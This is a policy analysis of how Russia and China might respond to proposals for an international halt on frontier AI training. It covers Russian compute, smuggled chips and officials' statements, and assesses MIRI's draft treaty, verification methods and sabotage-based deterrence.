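A Chinese counter-proposal would help distinguish between the three readings, particularly if it included a figure for training compute or specified the inspections China would allow. Beijing could express general support for "human control" under any of the three, so such a statement would not help.

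China's treatment of its own companies could provide stronger evidence, and outsiders could observe it without waiting for a negotiation. If the cyberspace regulator made Zhipu get permission before training a system that improves itself, China would be restricting one of its own companies without receiving any chips in return. That would make it hard to argue that Beijing rejects every limit on frontier development. If the regulator left such projects alone while officials kept warning about recursive self-improvement, that view would look more likely.

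## Russia's place in AI and its response to the slowdown calls

Russia has no model among the world's best, so a halt would stop much less work there than in China. Russia could still help or spoil a deal, because it has a veto in the UN Security Council, plenty of electricity and a poor record on small banned programmes. Russian officials commented on the slowdown calls within a day of Amodei's September essay, but none appears to have said what terms Russia would require to accept a halt.

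### Chips and computing power

Russia's largest publicly known AI clusters date from 2021. That November, the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, included three machines belonging to Yandex, Russia's biggest internet company, and a new one belonging to Sber, its biggest bank. Together the four had about 4,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If each chip does 100 trillion useful calculations a second, the four machines together would need about seven years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about five months to match the computation used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

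The United States and its allies stopped selling advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. TSMC also stopped making processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia's leading chipmaker, Mikron, prints circuits of about 90 nanometres, a size the best foreign factories reached more than twenty years ago.

Smugglers have filled part of the gap. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's best AI servers to Russia in five months. Each server holds eight chips, for a total of nearly 8,900. If each chip is three times as fast as an A100, this route brought in about six times the computing power of the four clusters from 2021. The chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months if they were combined in one place. Nobody has shown publicly that they are, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to enter them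 in rankings.

Russia's official targets suggest how far it expects to get. Its national AI strategy, as Putin amended it in February 2024, aimed for one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. On the benchmark that the TOP500 supercomputer ranking uses, one exaflop takes roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI put 100,000 of them into a single data centre in 2024.

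### Models, specialists and drones

Sber trained its GigaChat models itself, and in November 2025 it published the weights of a version with 702 billion parameters. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had begun training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. T-Bank, another large Russian lender, also built its models on Qwen.

Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, counts Russia as a leader in AI alongside the United States and China. He says its models may be about six to 12 months behind, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, but he did not say which foreign models he meant. If he meant American ones, Russia would be roughly level with China, which is hard to believe given Russia's shortage of chips. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and none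 from Russia. Tortoise Media, a British outlet, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI that year.

Oreshkin's claim is more plausible if it refers to the AI models Russians can use. A company that adapts each new Chinese open-weight model should never be much more than a few months behind the Chinese companies. But if they stopped advancing, it would soon stop too.

Russia has also lost many of the people who might have closed the gap. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year, though most still worked for Russian employers. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local investors for about $5.4 billion. The parent company kept more than a thousand employees and a data centre in Finland, renamed itself Nebius, and now rents AI chips to Microsoft. Putin replies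 that Russian researchers are among the most cited in the field, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). That may well be true of some of them, but it does not make up for a lack of chips.

Russia uses AI in Ukraine without needing frontier models. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone could find targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. If so, export controls had not kept such parts out of Russian weapons, and a cap on large training runs would not affect those weapons.

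### Few firms, close to the state

The Russian government owns just over half of Sber, which has helped to write the policy that governs its work. Sber drafted the 2019 national AI strategy and runs AI Journey, the annual conference where Putin makes his main speeches on AI. According to HSE University, Sber and a Moscow university also conducted a study of future AI research to inform the government's research programme.

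Putin has been moving control of AI policy closer to himself. He ordered officials to set up a headquarters for the AI industry because an existing centre under the digital ministry lacked the power to manage the industry, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*. In February 2026 he created a commission on AI, which will now revise the national strategy, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. In April he brought officials and the leading IT companies to the Kremlin to discuss faster AI adoption, as Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reported.

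Sber earns its money from banking, and Yandex from search, advertising and taxis, so a halt would not ruin either company. China's Zhipu, by contrast, has little to sell apart from its models. The Kremlin would therefore face weaker commercial opposition to a halt than Beijing would. Sber would still lose prestige. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in November 2025 that countries with their own large language models formed a new "nuclear club".

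Hardly anyone in Russia is pressing for a slowdown. There appears to be no Russian counterpart to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from employees of frontier companies, and the state has made any public campaign risky since 2022. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, has called for people to rein in AI "to avoid the Apocalypse", according to a headline from the radio station NSN. He is close to the Kremlin but has no known role in AI policy. In one survey, reported by Pravda.ru (2026), 80% of Russians thought that AI should assist people rather than decide for them in fields such as medicine. People can hold that view without wanting AI development to stop.

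The idea of international inspection has appeared in the Russian press. Alexander Finagin, an independent AI specialist, suggested to Kommersant that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might one day oversee data centres, make them disclose their customers and control sales of the newest chips. He expected Washington and Beijing to agree informally on the most critical points, but gave Russia no role in that agreement.

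### The first replies to Amodei

Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and is Putin's envoy for foreign investment, responded on 13 September, the day after the essay. "You can't put the genie back in the bottle," he wrote on X, according to TASS's *Slowing AI development no longer appears possible*. He said that slowing down would not work, but did not say that it would be undesirable.

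Dmitriev has reasons to want AI investment to continue. His fund helped found an alliance of Russian companies promoting AI in 2019. According to Defence24, he said in November 2026 that Chinese and even American colleagues were interested in joint projects, including data centres, and he advertised Russia's cheap energy to them. He is also one of Moscow's main contacts with Washington, where the president opposes a slowdown.

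Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, replied at greater length on 14 September. He said developers who wanted a pause were being disingenuous. According to RIAMO's *«Размажут мозги»* (2026), he thinks they fear for themselves rather than for humanity, because if an AI running a factory or transport hub makes planes collide or destroys a nuclear power station, people will come after its creators with lawsuits worth billions or with violence.

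The rest of Medvedev's post was much less dismissive. He wrote that the obvious step would be for countries to agree on general principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone at least some chance of controlling its development. But he expected corporate greed and human appetites to prevent it. He concluded that people could only count on the mercy of the winner, by which he meant the AI itself, according to Vesti.ru's *Медведев заявил, что миру нужно надеяться на милость ИИ* (2026).

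Medvedev often writes to provoke, so the post should not be treated as policy. But he doubted the developers' motives without denying the danger, and he blamed companies for the lack of an agreement without mentioning any Russian obstacle. Like China's newspapers, he did not rule out a deal between governments.

### National controls and talks by consensus

Russia gave a more official answer at the UN Security Council on 23 September, in a meeting called by France at which Amodei and Altman also spoke. Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that it was counterproductive to look at AI only in terms of risk. He accepted that AI carries risks and that human control is the main way to reduce them, but said that states decide at national level what form that control takes. He said international talks should be inclusive, consensus-based and between governments, according to RAPSI's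 *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ* (2026).

Repkin's examples of human control included limits on the types of target and on how long and where a system operates, as well as the ability to switch it off. These measures restrain a weapon in use but would not restrict the training of a more capable model. He also said that Western countries dominated the Security Council and might use it to impose their own approach. He preferred specialised forums, including the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, where Russia can block any decision.

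Repkin was closer to the American speaker, Michael Kratsios, than to the Chinese speaker, Fu Cong, on who should set the controls on AI. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. He wanted countries to keep their sovereignty over AI instead of handing responsibility to international organisations. Fu, now China's ambassador to the UN, called for a global system of governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures, according to CNews. Like Repkin, he wanted decisions to be made by consensus.

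Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, focused more on American power. In July he said that countries should discuss AI within the UN instead of in closed groups, because only the UN could guarantee the equality of states and non-interference in their affairs, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). In October he objected to Washington's new name for AI, "super intelligence". He linked the name to an American strategy of technological dominance that concentrates resources in a few states and companies and normalizes "illegitimate" sanctions, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

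Alimov objected to the American AI race rather than to a halt. His complaint could support a cap on those in the lead, but he did not propose one. He asked that sovereignty be respected and that developers obey national law, which would leave every government free to set its own limit or none.

Russian diplomats have described the danger in stronger terms when it suited their criticism of the AI race. In September 2025 Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's first deputy ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that rivals' attempts to outpace each other in AI might create existential risks, like those of the arms race, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. In October 2026 his superior, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that scientific advances are a threat only in the wrong hands. He saw no convincing grounds for new preventive limits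 on military AI, according to the regional outlet Mosregtoday. If Nebenzya's principle applied to frontier models too, it would exclude Amodei's main fear that a model might do harm even in the hands of careful people.

### Putin in 2017 and in 2026

On 1 September 2017 Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shared nuclear technology.

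He returned to the remark at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. According to Pravda.ru, he said the situation had changed dramatically since then, and that having even the latest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority" or lasting development. To lead, he said, a country had to reorganise its factories, government and public services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together.

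Putin may have changed his mind about what AI can do, but his new view also suits a country that cannot afford to compete for the best model. Sputnik reported that he told the conference that the most advanced models cost more and more, that their commercial success was probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects should consider the risk. He also acknowledged that some countries invest far more than Russia does, according to RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026).

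He has not become indifferent to AI. In April he said that only Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of building the country's foundation models, with Russian engineers controlling every parameter. He had earlier linked AI to the very existence of the Russian state, according to 360.ru's *Путин раскрыл значение языковых моделей ИИ* (2026). (Read strictly, the April rule would exclude a model that starts from Alibaba's weights, as YandexGPT 5 Pro did.)

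Much of Putin's November speech concerned dependence. He said Russia must not again end up in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He was recalling the foreign companies that left after 2022. He also feared that models would quietly pass on foreign values to millions of users. To address both concerns, he said Russia should build its own models and set its own requirements for their safety, quality and behaviour.

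He did want some limits. He ordered protection for the state, infrastructure, citizens and businesses, citing a surge of AI-assisted cyberattacks that specialists call "black October". He also called for a list of actions that AI agents may not take without a person, and for insurance against their mistakes. But he said Russia should not impose excessive prohibitions or try to block technologies, because "it just cannot be done". Dmitriev had given the same reason in September.

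Putin was discussing Russian regulation in the speech and did not address a mutual halt, but his remarks suggest two likely objections. He thinks that nobody can block a technology, so he would likely doubt that other countries were keeping to a halt. He also insists that Russia sets the rules for its own models, so he would likely object to a foreign body setting them unless Russia had a large say in that body.

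### Would signing cost Russia little?

One reason Russia might sign is that it has very little frontier work to stop. A mutual freeze would hold back the Americans and the Chinese, while Russian companies kept adapting existing models for banks, factories and drones. Russia could improve its own models for years before reaching a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also avoid spending money on what Putin considers a doubtful investment.

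The flaw is that Russia could get most of these benefits without signing. Suppose the United States and China halt whatever Russia does, and Russia is too weak to cause the catastrophe by itself. Let g be what Russia gains by carrying on, i the cost it attaches to inspection, and r the reward for signing or the penalty for refusing. Russia signs when

r > g + i.

Even if g is tiny, Russia has no reason to sign for nothing.

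The sum changes if the other two will halt only if Russia joins. Refusing would then let the race continue, which costs Russia a loss L as it falls further behind, plus its share of the risk. With the catastrophe costing 1,000, as in the earlier example, Russia signs when

r + L + 1,000p > i.

If L is 10 and p is 1%, Russia would accept an inspection cost of up to 20 without any reward.

Washington and Beijing would insist on a Russian signature only if Russia could spoil the halt, which is more likely under a low cap on training compute. Russia could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with the smuggled servers, but a training run the size of xAI's Grok 4 would take about six years on them.

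If a halt stopped Chinese companies from releasing better open-weight models, Yandex and T-Bank would have no newer ones to build on, whether or not Russia had signed. That gives Moscow a reason to discourage a halt before it happens, even if joining one already in place would require Russia to give up little.

### Would a halt lock Russia into an inferior position?

The opposing argument is that Russia would refuse a halt because it would make Russia's inferiority permanent and bring foreign inspectors to military sites. The first reason holds only if Russia expects to catch up, as with any country that is behind. Oreshkin's claim might encourage Russia's leaders to expect this, but Putin's remarks about foreign spending suggest that the gap is more likely to widen. In that case, a halt would suit Russia better than continued competition.

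Russia's inferiority in AI could still affect its response, because Moscow cares about the rank an agreement gives it, as its nuclear diplomacy shows. A treaty that listed the United States and China as the leading AI powers and put Russia among the rest would write into law an inferior position that Oreshkin publicly denies. Moscow would find it easier to accept the same cap for everyone, even though Russia could not reach it.

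The objection to inspectors seems stronger. Russia ended nuclear inspections during the war in Ukraine. At the April meeting, Putin linked AI to national defence, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Officers would probably resist inspections of any computing cluster that served the army.

Yet inspectors checking for very large training runs would have little reason to visit a drone factory. They would go to the biggest data centres, and Yandex has publicly named towns where some of its clusters are, such as Sasovo and Vladimir. A visit there would reveal little about location. It might reveal which forbidden chips Russia has and, from their serial numbers, who supplied them. Moscow could therefore refuse inspection of an ordinary commercial site to protect its smuggling routes. (No Russian official has given this reason; it is an inference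 from the trade in sanctioned servers.)

Russia would lose little by stopping frontier training but might lose a good deal by letting others check that it had stopped, so it would probably be much more willing to promise a halt than to accept a verified one.

### What Moscow could do

Russia has not said how it would respond to a halt, so the five courses below are inferences from its capacity, statements and conduct in other negotiations.

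Russia could **agree to a halt in return for sanctions relief or status**. Alimov complains about sanctions as well as dominance, and Dmitriev is already looking for American partners. According to Defence24, Russia, Ukraine and the United States resumed talks on the war in November after a nine-month break, so a wider deal might include technology. Status would be easier for Washington to offer than chips, and the Shenzhen declaration has already put Putin beside Trump and Xi.

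However, most of the sanctions exist because of Ukraine, and Western governments would be reluctant to trade them for restraint in a field where Russia is weak. Lifting the ban on chips would also give Russia the means to do the work the treaty was meant to stop. A formal seat therefore seems a more plausible reward than broad sanctions relief.

Russia could try to block a halt by insisting on consensus, which would fit what its diplomats ask for most often. If a UN conference negotiated the halt by consensus, Russia could delay it as it delayed the talks on autonomous weapons, and perhaps obtain concessions on sovereignty or access to technology. If the Security Council had to enforce the treaty, Russia could veto enforcement. But the United States and China could avoid both problems by negotiating only with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles in 1972.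 Obstructing a text that China wanted would also do Russia more harm than obstructing one supported mainly by small states.

If those two agreed without it, Russia could **stay out while others complied**. It could publicly cite Putin's dislike of "excessive prohibitions", though the first inequality would give it a private reason too. Russia would avoid inspections and have some chance to catch up. But it would need chips to do so, and both governments would have a new reason to stop their companies from supplying them. Russia would also have no say in the rules. Because its government wants the world to treat it as a leading AI power, this exclusion could hurt it more than a limit it was nowhere near reaching.

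Russia could also **host outlawed work** by its own laboratories or by foreign developers trying to escape the halt. It has enough electricity to do so. About 8,900 H100-class chips need roughly 12 megawatts with cooling, around 1% of what one large Russian reactor produces, and Putin has ordered new nuclear plants to power AI. Dmitriev is already inviting foreign data-centre projects. Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that attack targets abroad, which suggests that it will shelter illegal computing when the harm falls on other countries.

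The evidence against Russia pursuing a hidden project is stronger for large projects. A training run the size of Grok 4's would require bringing tens of thousands of chips into the country, and satellites could see the buildings and power lines. Engineers who could do the work have mostly been leaving Russia. A hidden project could also anger China, whose trade Russia needs. A smaller cluster running copied models or testing new methods would be much easier to hide, and it more closely resembles the forbidden work Moscow has done before.

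Finally, Russia might **follow Beijing**. Russia relies on Chinese open-weight models and electronics, and at the start of 2025 Putin told his government and Sber to develop cooperation with China on AI. China voted for Russia's UN resolution on AI in November, as did India, Brazil and Iran, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию* (2026). Moscow and Beijing both present themselves as defenders of poorer countries against an American monopoly.

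Russia and China are less close diplomatically than the vote suggests. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian text, but China did not. Only 79 states voted for it, whereas 140 supported China's resolution of July 2024, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites a UN press release that gives 47 abstentions on the Russian text, not the 42 in Russian reports.) China can attract countries that Russia cannot, so it gains little from letting Moscow lead.

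Russia also takes some positions on AI independently of China. It votes against resolutions on autonomous weapons when China abstains. In May Putin announced his own international AI alliance that would bring together business and scientific figures from several countries, according to *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). His warning about models trained on foreign values applies to Chinese models such as Qwen as much as to ChatGPT. In Shenzhen, he offered Asia-Pacific leaders cooperation on AI on condition that it respected national sovereignty and protected data, according to Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

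China's choice would probably matter more to Russia than anything the United States offered. If China refused a halt, Russia could refuse too and keep receiving Chinese models. If China accepted one, its companies would stop supplying those models whether or not Russia joined, and refusing would isolate Russia from both leading powers. Russia would then probably ask for a place in the negotiations, sign late and try to exempt its military sites from inspection.

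## How each might respond to the terms of a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who campaign for a halt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the most detailed text for one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains fifteen draft articles and explains the reasoning behind each. They accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough about AI to sign. Neither China nor Russia appears to have commented on the draft, so their likely responses must be inferred from their stated positions and from how they treated earlier limits.

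The draft uses "superintelligence" in its older sense and defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which project will produce such an AI, so the articles restrict the training, chips and research that might lead to it.

| Provision | Number | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | About two years of work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 28 hours for 10,000 |
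| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | About ten weeks for 16 H100s |
| Prior approval and monitoring | Above 10²² FLOP | About a week for 16 H100s |
| Registration of chips | Any group faster than 16 H100s | Hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Deadline for the register | 120 days | Updates at least every 90 days after that |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries, including Russia, would join later. The two countries would run it through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. An equal seat would be a gain for Beijing, which has complained about being excluded.

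### Limits on training

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what companies already use to train models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times as much, and xAI's Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They say the agreement would cede the American lead, but companies could keep running their existing models, the best of which are American.

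China would therefore lose its chance to catch up by training, and it would probably ask for a higher cap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the limits in rival proposals. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest 10²⁵ FLOP, which would let Moonshot repeat its run but stop xAI from repeating Grok 4. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, propose a ban at 10²⁷. Both companies could keep training under that limit, but American developers would make better use of the higher cap because they have far more chips. A figure near 10²⁵ would suit Beijing best, as Washington would also notice, for the same reason that China signed the nuclear test ban only after finishing its last warheads.

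The draft also leaves a gap that favours China. Training takes roughly six calculations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on 800,000 answers from an American model, each 5,000 tokens long. The run takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Chinese companies could therefore continue this kind of training, called distillation, without anyone's approval if they still had access to the American models.

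A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would barely affect Russia, but the draft treaty's limits would constrain it. The four Russian clusters of 2021 could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 26 days, and the smuggled servers could do so in four if combined. Russian companies could still adapt foreign open-weight models, but for any run above 10²² FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to be in the data centre and approve it in writing, and the treaty's staff could examine the code and data. Putin insists on Russian control of the country's models, so Moscow would probably ask to license its own runs, or at least to have a Russian inspector with the same right of refusal in American and Chinese data centres.

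### Registering chips and controlling new ones

Each member would list the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available. It would also move small clusters into larger monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The register would require both leading powers to disclose their chips at the same time, unlike Baruch's proposed uranium survey.

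Disclosure would expose Huawei's output and show which of China's foreign chips arrived illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China. Beijing would want a promise that nobody would use the serial numbers to punish past buyers. Moscow has the same worry about its smuggled servers.

In return, members could buy AI chips from one another with a "presumption of approval". That would give Chinese developers the concession they need most by reversing the American export controls on finished chips. It would also give Russia a legal way to buy chips, which the governments that sanctioned it over Ukraine would resist.

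The terms for China's own chipmakers are much worse. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Council members, so Washington could still keep the Dutch company ASML's best machines out of China. The draft also restricts research into faster AI chips and better ways to make them. Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have to stop advancing while still behind Nvidia and TSMC, and the Council could cap how many chips anyone produced. Beijing has already denied its companies foreign chips to help domestic suppliers. It might refuse these limits on chipmaking even if it liked the cap on training, or ask for an exception that lets Chinese factories match what foreign ones can already do.

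Taiwan raises a separate problem, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it would check the whole draft for wording that treated Taiwan as a state.

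### Limits on research

The training cap would weaken quickly without a limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²³ next year and 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100s could do in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved about two years of ordinary progress.

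The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for spreading training across many small sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of.

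A ban on developing more efficient methods would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese developers rely on these methods to cope with a shortage of chips. American companies would have to stop such work too, but they would still have more computing power. The Ministry of State Security would probably object even more strongly to American officials questioning Chinese scientists. Beijing could offer to enforce the ban itself and send reports, or to ban only systems that rewrite their own goals, as its adviser Gao Wen would.

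Russia has less research to give up, and its record suggests that it would sign this clause and keep a small laboratory. In 2015 it also left one of the organizations the draft uses as a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in the 1990s and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

Negotiators would probably cut the research limits first, as happened with the biological weapons treaty. Without those limits, the training cap would have to fall every year to have the same effect.

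### What inspectors could check now

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what is visible with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast each site could break the cap.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site with heavy power lines | 3 hours |
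| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container | 4 months |

Detection gets much harder below about 10,000 chips. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. That is one open study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Power records are of limited use because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, and a foreign government would need the local utility to share the records.

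Algorithmic progress makes this worse. If the computing power needed for a given job falls by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years, and the building that houses them may look like a hospital in satellite images.

Tracking chips from the factory is more promising, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

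Inside a declared site, inspectors would check the workload, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as a computer program, such as one that develops or runs an AI model. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of declared workloads to see whether the results match. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off and check that the chips stayed off.

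Nobody appears to have tried this full set of methods on a working data centre whose operator wanted to cheat. Scher and colleagues think it will take another two to five years to develop chips that could report reliably on their own use, even against a skilled government. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate concealment needs more study, and they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They still think the regime would work inside declared sites, because inspectors could always shut a site down. Inspectors could technically do this, but a government that wanted to keep the site running could refuse to let them.

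The draft would subject sensitive sites to lighter inspection, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, because the openness needed to verify compliance can also harm a country's security. The Chinese and Russian armed forces would try to have as many sites as possible classed as sensitive.

The draft also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each veto searches of their own sites. This veto would give China stronger protection than it asked for in the chemical weapons talks. Russia would have no veto, so the United States and China could together order a search there, and Russia would demand the same right to refuse.

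Both governments would probably try to delete the rules on whistleblowers. These would require members to protect citizens who told foreigners about a secret data centre, and to offer asylum to informants from other countries, which would have covered the defector Pasechnik.

### Six months of undetected work

A country that trained in secret for six months while its rival kept the agreement would gain 7.5 points on Epoch's index if its best model improved by 15 points a year, close to the recent pace at the frontier. That would bring China almost level with the United States from 8 points behind, or extend the United States' lead from 8 points to 15.5.

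A hidden project would probably move more slowly. In six months, a site with 1,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, nearly three times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 but about 3% of that used for Grok 4. At a fifth of the normal pace, the cheating country would gain 1.5 points in that time, which its rival could probably tolerate. But if AI systems were doing the research and progress ran at five times the normal pace, it would gain 37.5 points, nearly five times the present gap.

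An official who doubts recursive self-improvement can accept an inspection system that misses small sites for months. One who expects it soon may want either much stricter inspection or no agreement.

### Using force, and leaving

If sanctions and other pressure failed, a member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb it. In an emergency, the member could attack without trying anything else first. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression, and the Council would review it. Members as well as outsiders could be targets.

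The draft treaty would give China a legal basis for stopping an American project, but China would have to accept in advance that the United States might attack a Chinese one. China would most likely ask to remove the references to force and to send disputes to the UN Security Council. Russia would want the same changes, since it has a veto in the Security Council but would have none in the treaty's own Council. The United States might lose little by agreeing, since it could still answer a serious violation with force. Acheson and Lippmann made this argument about the Baruch Plan.

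The terms for leaving would be just as hard to accept. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For China that would mean dismantling an industry. The requirement also seems unenforceable against a nuclear power, because a government that has decided to leave has little reason to hand over the hardware it needs to compete in frontier AI.

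### Restraint by the threat of sabotage

States might restrain one another without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

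Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could secretly degrade a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb it. Because each government knows this, none dares to try building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

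The threat of sabotage can work on a government that sees no danger in AI, unlike an appeal to shared risk. In the payoff example, a leader that races alone gains 40 if there is no chance of catastrophe. If sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves the leader with a loss of 20 in ruined equipment instead, the leader's expected payoff is 40(1 − s) − 20s, or 40 − 60s, which is negative once s is above two-thirds. An American president who calls the danger a hoax would still have a reason to hold back if he believed the sabotage would probably work.

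Moscow might well prefer mutual threats of sabotage to the draft treaty. It would not have to register chips, admit inspectors or ask an American to approve a Russian training run. Russia also has experienced hackers and no frontier project for anyone to sabotage in return. The threat would appeal to Beijing because it bears hardest on whoever is ahead, whereas a freeze would keep China in second place. Beijing could also deny any sabotage it carried out. But Chinese laboratories would become the main target if they overtook the American ones, and Beijing could hardly defend the policy in public while calling for respect for sovereignty.

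The main criticism is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but accepts that deterrence risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against covert sabotage and cyberattack, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous. The best-known precedents are the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They do not settle whether sabotage would start a war, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

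The threat of sabotage also depends on seeing the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Small hidden sites would be as hard for a saboteur to find as for an inspector. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because models improve in steps and no single release clearly marks a bid for dominance. If copies of the model survive elsewhere, an attack on a data centre may do no more than delay the project.

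Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals partly observe them. These steps would make misunderstandings less likely and a strike less deadly. A supporter could add that sabotage only needs to delay a project if a rival can repeat it. But Moscow and Beijing would hope to avoid such observation by choosing deterrence over a treaty. They would get less secrecy than they expected and have no agreed way to prove their innocence after a false alarm.

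### Who has to sign first

Scher and colleagues would start the halt with the United States and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, but that if both countries stopped, the next-closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. The two governments could use that time to bring in other countries, rewarding them with access to chips and pressuring them with sanctions.

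The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect without China or France, but the nuclear test ban treaty still cannot take effect until every state on a fixed list ratifies it. If an AI treaty required Russia's signature to take effect, Moscow could likewise block it before any halt in training began.

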